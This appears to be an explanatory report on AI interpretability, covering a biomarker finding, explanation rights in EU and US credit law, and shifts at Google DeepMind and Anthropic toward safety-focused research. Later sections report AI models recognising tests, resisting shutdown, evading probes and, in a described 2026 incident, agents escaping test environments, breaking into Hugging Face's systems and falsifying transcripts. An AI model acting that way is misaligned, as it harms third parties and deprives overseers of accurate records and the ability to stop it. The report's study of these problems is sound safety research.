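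### What a model had learned about Alzheimer's disease

The most ambitious use is to extract scientific findings from a model. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, built a model called Pleiades that could detect Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. Goodfire says the model was highly accurate, but Prima Mente couldn't tell which signals it was using. The company had to decide which of thousands of possible biomarkers deserved expensive laboratory work.

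Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Some fragments carry methylation, chemical marks that help control which genes are active. According to the biotechnology news outlet GEN, Pleiades could reconstruct these fragments with 83 per cent accuracy for each DNA letter, and its reconstructions matched 91 per cent of the original methylation patterns.

Goodfire examined Pleiades's internals and found that patterns in the length of the DNA fragments dominated its decisions. Methylation had been an obvious candidate for the signal, since the model was designed to study it. The finding has a plausible biological explanation, because DNA in a cell winds around proteins that protect it from being cut in some places and leave it exposed in others. According to GEN, fragmentation patterns reflect the positions of these proteins and how the cell died.

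To test the idea, Goodfire trained a much simpler classifier that used only fragment length. Given one random person with Alzheimer's and one without it, this classifier would rank the person with the disease higher 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* reports that the classifier also worked in an independent group of people.

This is good evidence that fragment length contains information about Alzheimer's, but less direct evidence that Pleiades uses it, since a model may not use every signal that predicts a disease. A more direct test would alter the fragment lengths, keep everything else as similar as possible and measure how much the model's predictions changed. This may not matter much to Prima Mente, because a simple measurement that detects the disease would be valuable even if Goodfire had misunderstood the model that suggested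 it.

The medical claim needs separate checks because fragment lengths might differ if clinics stored or processed blood from patients and healthy volunteers differently. Success in a second cohort makes this less likely, unless the same difference occurred there. Goodfire calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data). But Goodfire also writes in its customer story that the biomarkers are still undergoing experimental validation, so the finding is a promising hypothesis for now.

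Goodfire's work on Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute, has gone through more outside scrutiny and appeared in *Nature*. The researchers found features for the protein-coding parts of genes and for common shapes within proteins. Biologists already knew about both, so the features could be checked but weren't discoveries. Goodfire has also used Evo 2 to predict which genetic variants cause disease. It reports leading accuracy on 839,000 variants in ClinVar, a public database, and has released predictions for all 4.2 million variants there.

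### Market forecasts and compliance software

Consultancies publish forecasts of the market for explainable AI, often in billions of dollars. These forecasts are weak evidence of research spending, partly because forecasters have to decide what to count. Suppose a bank pays $2 million for a loan-processing system that includes a screen listing the reasons for each refusal. One forecaster could count the whole $2 million and another only $50,000 for the screen. The supplier may not have priced the screen separately, so an outsider can't tell which figure is better.

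Small changes in the assumed growth rate also have a large effect on a forecast. A $1 billion market grows to about $6 billion in ten years at 20 per cent a year, but to nearly $14 billion at 30 per cent. Forecasting firms often sell to companies and investors who hope the market will grow, so the firms have little reason to choose the lower rate.

Even an accurate figure would combine spending that adds to what researchers know about explaining models with spending that doesn't. A supplier can take free software such as SHAP, add record-keeping and printed reports, and sell the package as explainability. A bank may get good value from it, particularly if it needs an orderly record of its decisions. But the purchase adds nothing to researchers' knowledge unless the supplier spends some of the money on testing whether the software's scores are faithful to the bank's network.

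## What do the law and regulated businesses ask of an explanation?

In the European Union, at least three laws could entitle the refused loan applicant to an explanation. In the United States, the lender would have to give her its main reasons for refusing. None of these laws requires a particular technique, such as SHAP, so lenders have to work out which kinds of explanation satisfy the law.

### The European data protection regulation

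The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. One example it gives is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A bank may still automate such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. When the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must let the applicant ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

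Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to see their personal data and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions a right to an explanation of a decision only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding by itself, so scholars disputed for years whether the right existed.

Having a loan officer sign each refusal does not necessarily exempt a bank from these rules. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes the 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. By the same reasoning, the GDPR would probably protect the applicant if the loan officer almost always follows the network's estimate, but perhaps not if she weighs it against other evidence.

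### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's highest court settled the dispute over the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was false. Researchers who study explanation methods would call such false information unfaithful. She had reason to suspect it only because a good score didn't fit with a refusal.

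The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose:

- the personal data it had processed, such as her date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The company would also have to give CK a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

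Instead of adopting this list, the Court of Justice ruled that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the company used, and the company must provide it even if the system is complex. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

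The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness. Enforcing it is the harder problem. The Vienna court worried that companies could give false information if nobody could verify it. The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that people can check their personal data under another part of Article 15. The refused applicant could therefore discover that the bank had recorded three missed payments instead of two, but not whether missed payments raised her estimate to 31 per cent. A data protection authority is better placed to find out, because it can demand all the information it needs, including the results of running the network again with one value changed.

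Enforcement can also be slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, but the city authority that had to enforce the decision thought the company had already told CK enough. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years later, and the case still had to return to Vienna.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much of it the person may see.

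The bank can often explain a single refusal without revealing much about its network. If it tells the applicant that £4,000 more income would have been enough, it reveals only one point at which the network's decision changes, and a competitor would need many such answers to copy the network. Giving her the full formula would reveal much more and help her less. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to checking whether the explanation is faithful, since that may require other customers' scores or access to the network. Authorities have a duty of professional secrecy, so they can examine this material without making it public.

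### The new consumer credit rules

The revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. According to SmarterArticles, it gives applicants a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of that processing and its effect on the decision. Applicants can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

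This right is easier to use than the GDPR's because it applies even when automated processing is only part of the decision. It would cover a decision by a loan officer who treated the 31 per cent as one consideration among several. *The Right to Explanation of a Credit Score*, a law journal article, recommends reading the directive together with the GDPR and the AI Act.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and countries have moved at different speeds, so an applicant's position may depend on where she lives. In Germany, Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026* explains consumers' rights under the new credit law. In early October, Brussels gave Spain two months to adapt its rules, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026).

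### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives people a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

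The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may add little for someone refused credit, who can use the GDPR and the consumer credit rules. It could matter more to a job applicant if a manager considers an AI system's ranking but makes the final decision, which the GDPR may not cover.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. The regulation does not mention Article 86, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the amendments leave the dates of other obligations unchanged. On a literal reading, then, the right already applies.

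However, the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027 and that Article 86 therefore can't apply to it before then, and the text is unclear on this point.

The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. The bank could therefore keep its present network outside the Act for years. But existing systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

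### The American duty to give reasons

American law has a narrower and more concrete requirement. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state its specific principal reasons. It may not just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The bank therefore couldn't just write that her estimated risk was 31 per cent and its limit was 25. Lenders usually give no more than four reasons, often in standard phrases such as "card balances too high". The duty also applies when a person makes the decision without AI.

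The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued guidance on applying this duty to complex algorithms in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). A later circular covered the proper use of sample forms for refusals. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

The duty did not change. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) explains that the bureau regards guidance as generally non-binding and as creating no substantive rights. But the bureau was also reducing enforcement, so lenders now have less official advice on explaining black-box models and probably less fear of punishment for explaining them badly.

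### Which explanations would be enough?

A lender could give the applicant an attribution score for each input feature, a counterfactual or the network's full formula. The Court of Justice has commented on formulas and counterfactuals under the GDPR. The other answers in this table are inferences from the wording of the laws.

| Law | What the bank must tell her | Attribution scores | One counterfactual | Full formula |
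|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Which of her data it used, and the procedure and principles it actually applied | Probably not enough alone | May be enough, depending on the case | Not enough if complex |
| Consumer Credit Directive | The logic and risks of the automated processing, and its effect on the decision | Part of the answer | Part of the answer | Not comprehensible to most people |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Could help identify the main elements | Part of the answer | Unlikely to be clear enough |
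| US Regulation B | Its specific principal reasons | Useful if faithful and put into words | Probably not enough alone | Does not pick out the reasons |

If the bank gives only one counterfactual, about the £4,000, the applicant won't learn that it also used her postcode. A safer letter in Europe would list all five input features, give her estimate and the bank's limit, describe how a person can review the decision, and offer two or three counterfactuals. If the bank had used its points table instead of the network, it could print the whole rule in a few lines, and the Court's objection to complex formulas would hardly apply.

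Attribution scores best fit the American duty to state the principal reasons for refusing credit, because they rank the factors behind a decision. Suppose one analyst calculates that missed payments added 6 points to a refused applicant's estimated risk, debts added 4 and her short time in the job added 3, while her income subtracted 2. These account for the 11-point gap between the average estimate and hers. Another analyst, who fills in missing values differently, attributes 5 points to debts, 4 to postcode and 2 to missed payments. The two analysts would give her different reasons for the same refusal. Both lists would be specific, but the duty doesn't determine which method the bank should use.

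Some researchers doubt that technical explanations can satisfy European law. SmarterArticles reports that the Polish legal scholar Łukasz Górski calls them a "regulatory fiction", and that three German researchers have shown that people can't use popular methods to find out whether a decision about them was wrong. Even so, explanations could help people contest decisions. No explanation of the network could prove that a rejected loan applicant would have repaid the loan, but she doesn't need that proof to contest the refusal. She could show that the bank used a false record or that it shouldn't have considered her postcode. Attribution scores could help her find these grounds, provided the bank also shows her the data behind them.

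### How banks and supervisors are responding

Some work in finance goes beyond explaining refusals to customers. In the Risk.net podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interview two quantitative analysts at Barclays about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. A bank may want this kind of monitoring even where no customer has a right to an explanation, because it is responsible for what its systems do. The podcast is evidence that analysts at Barclays are developing such methods, but not that the bank relies on them for lending.

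Scotland's regulatory innovation lab, FRIL, also awarded £200,000 of public money to four smaller financial technology companies building tools to make AI more transparent, according to Disrupts' *FRIL awards £200k to four fintechs building explainable AI for finance*. The average grant of £50,000 is enough to develop or test a product but far less than Goodfire's funding. Disrupts links the grants to tighter oversight of algorithmic finance by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority.

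Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, also wants to pay closer attention to how banks use AI, according to PYMNTS's *German Financial Regulator BaFin to Monitor Banks’ AI Use* (2026). This could lead banks to keep better records of their models, but it doesn't by itself create a new standard for explanations.

Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that European banks welcomed the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules. From August, they still had to tell customers when they were using a chatbot. Their relief suggests they expected compliance to be a burden, although the postponed rules cover far more than explanations.

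### Compliance as a reason to explain

Afroogh and colleagues say that the GDPR made explainability a compliance issue for companies. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, however, only 8.8 per cent of users of post-hoc methods named compliance as a goal. Most of those users worked in academia, so the figure is weak evidence about banks.

Even at banks, a survey could find few engineers who name compliance as their goal. An engineer may use SHAP to find a faulty branch code, while a lawyer in another department decides what the refusal letter must contain. The law can also determine whether the bank may use a neural network, even if nobody studies the network for legal reasons. If the bank can't explain its refusals well enough, it may have to choose a simpler model, and the engineer would then describe her goal as building an accurate model that the bank is allowed to use.

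Compliance also doesn't always require a post-hoc method. A lender that uses only a points table has the same legal duties, but the survey's main results exclude people who used only interpretable models. There is therefore good evidence that regulation made explanations necessary for lenders, but not that it drives most research on explanation methods.

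## How have AI companies changed what researchers work on?

AI companies influence research methods more directly than the law, which decides what a lender must explain but leaves those methods open. The companies employ many of the people who study the internal workings of language models, and they control who else may examine the strongest models. Since 2025, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have stopped treating full understanding of a network as their main goal and turned to narrower safety problems.

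### The plan for an "MRI for AI"

In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei described a "brain scan" that would probably find many kinds of fault in a model, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, as a doctor might use MRI before and after treatment. Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

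Amodei wanted to look inside models because he didn't trust their behaviour as evidence of honesty. He wrote that relying on it was a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He also thought AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it unacceptable to know so little about how such systems work.

Amodei wrote in the essay that Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. That would put the share found at about 3 per cent at most. In a more encouraging exercise, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some of them with interpretability tools.

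Amodei bet strongly on reliable diagnosis of very advanced AI within five to ten years, or 2030 at the earliest. The 2027 goal was more modest because it covered only "most" problems, but it is hard to check because nobody knows how many problems there are. A scan that finds 40 problems has found most of them if there are 50, but only 8% if there are 500.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He admitted that he had once held the view he was criticising. He later corrected the post because Amodei had not explicitly called interpretability the only reliable way to detect deception. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said he no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. He preferred to combine several imperfect safeguards, and thought a moderately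 reliable method of finding deception would still be very useful.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

That autumn, Anthropic gave Nanda a good example when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release for misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful actions that its developers did not intend. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which show that the model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios built to elicit it, but that its output expressed suspicion of a test in more than 80. Apollo Research, which also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025).

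Anthropic's researchers tried to remove the suspicion and see whether the good behaviour remained. One of their simplest methods used the sentences "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". In simplified form, they recorded the model's activation for each, took the difference as a direction v, and subtracted some of it from the activation h during a test:

$$v=h_{\text{fictional}}-h_{\text{real}},\qquad h'=h-\alpha v$$

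Here α sets how strongly they steered the model. The later layers then worked with h′ instead of h.

The steered model mentioned tests less often, and steering along some directions brought back the harmful actions. Their rate reached 8 to 9 per cent in the worst settings but was between 0 and 5 per cent in most. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so the changes did not come simply from disturbing the network.

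The score of zero therefore probably depended in part on the model's suspicion. The 8 per cent figure comes from the settings with the largest effect, in scenarios designed to produce misbehaviour, so it is a poor guide to how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Even at those settings, the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which took the harmful action about 11 per cent of the time.

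The experiment also doesn't show why the model behaved well. It might do so only when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic thinks it more likely that recognising a test reminded the model of its principles. Nanda's team raises another possibility, which it doubts, that the subtracted direction also contained ideas related to misbehaviour, so removing it created the harmful actions instead of revealing them. The random directions can't rule this out, because they would not contain those ideas.

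Training apparently made the tests easier for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to recognise. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. A later model, Claude Sonnet 5, mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic says the newer model's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but it has so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

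### Google DeepMind's change of course

In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that years of attempts at near-complete understanding contributed almost nothing to this success, and that subtracting one activation from another was enough to steer the model. He is right about the steering, but the features that grew during training helped Anthropic see what had changed.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced their team's new direction on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They gave three reasons for the change. Models had become capable enough for researchers to directly study problems such as their ability to recognise when they are being tested. Ambitious interpretability work, including the team's own, had made disappointing progress. And most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, that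 of large models acting as agents in complicated settings and reasoning at length.

The team's work on sparse autoencoders had influenced the decision. For much of 2024, the team tried to rebuild activations more accurately from fewer features, but it didn't know how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful. Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year. He learned more from practical tests, which showed that the method was good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but worse than simple methods at detecting a known concept.

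The team now starts with a long-term goal, which it calls a North Star, and chooses a proxy task, a test on today's models that should measure progress toward it. At the bank, the engineer's goal might be to find faults that nobody suspects. As a proxy task, a colleague could secretly train the network to depend on one branch's code and see whether she discovers it. But a badly chosen task can mislead researchers. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could do well on a test by catching only explicit admissions and still miss strategic deception.

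They also recommend trying the simplest method first. Nanda told Wiblin about a model that had been given a set of maths problems and sometimes prevented its own shutdown, even though the researchers had asked it not to. His team read the chain of thought first and would have used more complicated tools only if that had not been enough. The model seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more, it stopped resisting, and they ended the project.

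Google DeepMind set out its new priorities in a companion post. If a model inserts a security flaw into important code, the team wants to be able to tell whether the model was carrying out a plan or was confused. The team also wants probes that can monitor models in use with little compute, and ways to influence what models learn. In one such method, called preventative steering, researchers add the direction for an unwanted trait during training to reduce the pressure on the model to learn that trait, then leave the direction out when people use the model. They still have to show that this works better than improving the training data.

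The team has kept some basic research, particularly on models that reason in writing. A circuit-tracing graph covers the choice of a single token, but such a model may write thousands before it answers, and it picks each one partly at random. One method that the team has supervised measures how much a sentence in the reasoning affects the final answer:

$$\text{effect of } s = P(\text{right}\mid\text{text up to the end of } s)-P(\text{right}\mid\text{text before } s)$$

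Suppose researchers have the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. If it reaches the right answer 40 times from before the sentence and 85 times from after, the sentence raises the chance of success by about 45 percentage points. This measure can miss an essential step if the model nearly always writes an equivalent sentence when it starts from the earlier point, because the two success rates will then be almost the same.

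Researchers on the team may still follow their curiosity, but after a set period, often two weeks, they are expected to check whether they have found anything that holds up on a concrete task.

### Anthropic's change of course

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. It now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

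One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. People investigating these incidents need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and its written reasoning may not show this.

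The team's two main practical aims are to detect misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, researchers look for causes by changing the context, having the model respond again, examining its activations and trying to locate the parts of the network responsible. AI research agents have made some early progress with the last step.

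Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text has gone better. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these translation tools in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Unless their reliability improves very quickly, Anthropic will enter 2027 well short of Amodei's goal.

An unreliable monitor can still be worth running if it makes different mistakes from the others. Suppose one monitor reads a model's text and catches 80 of 100 harmful actions, while a second reads its activations and catches only 50. The second will catch about 10 of the 20 that the first missed if their misses are unrelated, but none if it misses the same 20.

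The misses may be related, because a model could learn to evade both. Henry cites an experiment in which researchers cut a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over training. AISI says many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

Anthropic still does basic research on model cognition and on how models apply what they have learned to new situations. It lists recent studies of emotion concepts and of the "mental workspace" for thoughts that don't appear in a model's output. This research overlaps with applied work. The workspace study also produced the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading unwritten steps in a model's reasoning, which is directly relevant to the monitoring problem.

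The two companies also organise their research differently. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds concrete tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not especially helpful during the research. His group tends to start from a puzzling behaviour and try many tools until they understand what is happening.

OpenAI's researchers have also taken up applied questions. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes earlier work that compared a model before and after the training that made it misbehave. The researchers looked for the sparse autoencoder features that changed most, which narrowed the search for a cause.

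### Should practical tasks decide what researchers study?

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to the kind of reasoning in DeepMind's announcement. He argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody can say in advance how the greatest ones will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world, then considering only plans that would work within ten years. More broadly, he complained that many safety researchers had stopped trying to understand intelligence deeply. He thought pragmatic interpretability was a step in the same direction, though more principled than much of the other work he had in mind.

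Nanda and colleagues accept part of this. They think curiosity-driven research may produce the largest breakthroughs and want some researchers to continue with it, though they disagree among themselves about how much to support. But they think the next researcher to join the field should probably choose practical work, because most interpretability researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work.

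Examples such as Newton and Darwin don't settle the matter, because few of the curious people who found nothing are remembered. Ngo's objection is more convincing against a two-week deadline than against proxy tasks in general. A theory may take years to make a useful prediction, but it should eventually make one. Researchers can test a prediction about a model's behaviour without knowing what the theory will be good for.

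In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh makes a different criticism, arguing that interpretability is judged both by what researchers learn about a model and by whether a method improves a practical result, such as reducing deception. Methods that use a model's internals take extra work, yet compete with simpler methods that don't use them. Researchers may then drop a method that teaches them something about the model because it does worse on the practical measure.

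Proxy tasks can end up rewarding only changes in behaviour, but a practical task can also test understanding. One example is finding a goal that another team has hidden in a model.

The main example in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is the natural language autoencoder. yogesh thinks it may fail by both measures, since nobody can trace a statement in its descriptions to a particular part of the activation, and the statement may be invented. The inability to trace statements seriously limits what the method can explain. But in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions led researchers to faulty training examples, so they were useful in at least one investigation even though many of their details were false.

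Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the outcome was entirely foreseeable. He left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems because he doubted the approach. He blames its long dominance partly on a culture of "genius worship", particularly around Chris Olah. Hendrycks deserves credit for expressing his doubts before the results came in. However, he didn't predict which parts of interpretability would fail by leaving it off a list, and the field also produced the probes and steering that companies now use.

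Other researchers still aim for full understanding. *Reverse engineering* names academics such as David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov alongside researchers at companies. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire recently made a bold case for this aim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers, including him, misread the evidence for superposition. If he is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons and have much less need for sparse autoencoders.

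Cammarata's evidence begins with InceptionV1, an early image network with a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says he found that the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with its size and training data unchanged, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of them.

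He also says that researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters. Henry notes that these figures come from preliminary audits, and that the one graph of a trillion-parameter model shows a hand-picked part of it. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people can explain less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models.

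The two estimates may differ so widely because they measure different things. Someone could correctly label every neuron and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce one answer. Cammarata's results make full understanding seem less hopeless than it did in 2025, especially for image networks. But his claim about language models needs independent tests on neurons he didn't choose.

### How companies shape university research

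University researchers can pursue either kind of work, but they often depend on companies for the means to do it. For example, *AxBench* tested steering on two of Google's Gemma 2 models using published features and labels, so the researchers didn't have to train and label sparse autoencoders themselves. Poor labels explained part of the method's weak result, so the comparison partly measured the quality of what others had released.

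Released tools can also influence what researchers study. The J++ team published its code, ready-made lenses and an online demonstration on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A student can start working with that lens and model in an afternoon, whereas building a new method might take months. Sharing tools avoids a lot of duplicated work, but it also gives researchers a reason to choose questions that the available tools can answer.

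Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, give outsiders more independence. Nanda told Wiblin that anyone could have done the shutdown study on a good open reasoning model. Model size is a bigger obstacle for work on activations. Henry puts the open model Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, just storing them would fill 35 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

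Companies also recruit from the same small field, which Nanda put at a couple of hundred people in 2025. In his essay, Amodei urged academics to work on interpretability, suggested that neuroscientists consider it and advertised jobs on Anthropic's team. The Anthropic Fellows Program brings in outside researchers to work with the company's staff. Kola Ayonrinde led the J++ project there and wrote it up with Lindsey. Anthropic credits three people with the fellows' project on averaging activations over a turn of conversation. Both projects improved methods that Anthropic already used. They show how a company can direct newcomers' work, but they don't show how many researchers it has drawn away from universities.

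The largest difference is access to closed models. Anthropic could steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it had the model's parameters, and a university group couldn't have repeated the experiment through the public service. Even other companies face this limit. Nanda and colleagues report that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown despite the clearer instruction that had worked on their own model, but they couldn't investigate properly because the Codex models were closed.

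Investigators invited in by a company may also get only part of what they need. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their closed test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry reports that staff from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

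Henry suggests giving a smaller open model the same inputs and reading its activations instead. A university could do this without a company's permission, but the smaller model might represent the same situation differently, and only someone with access to the closed model could check.
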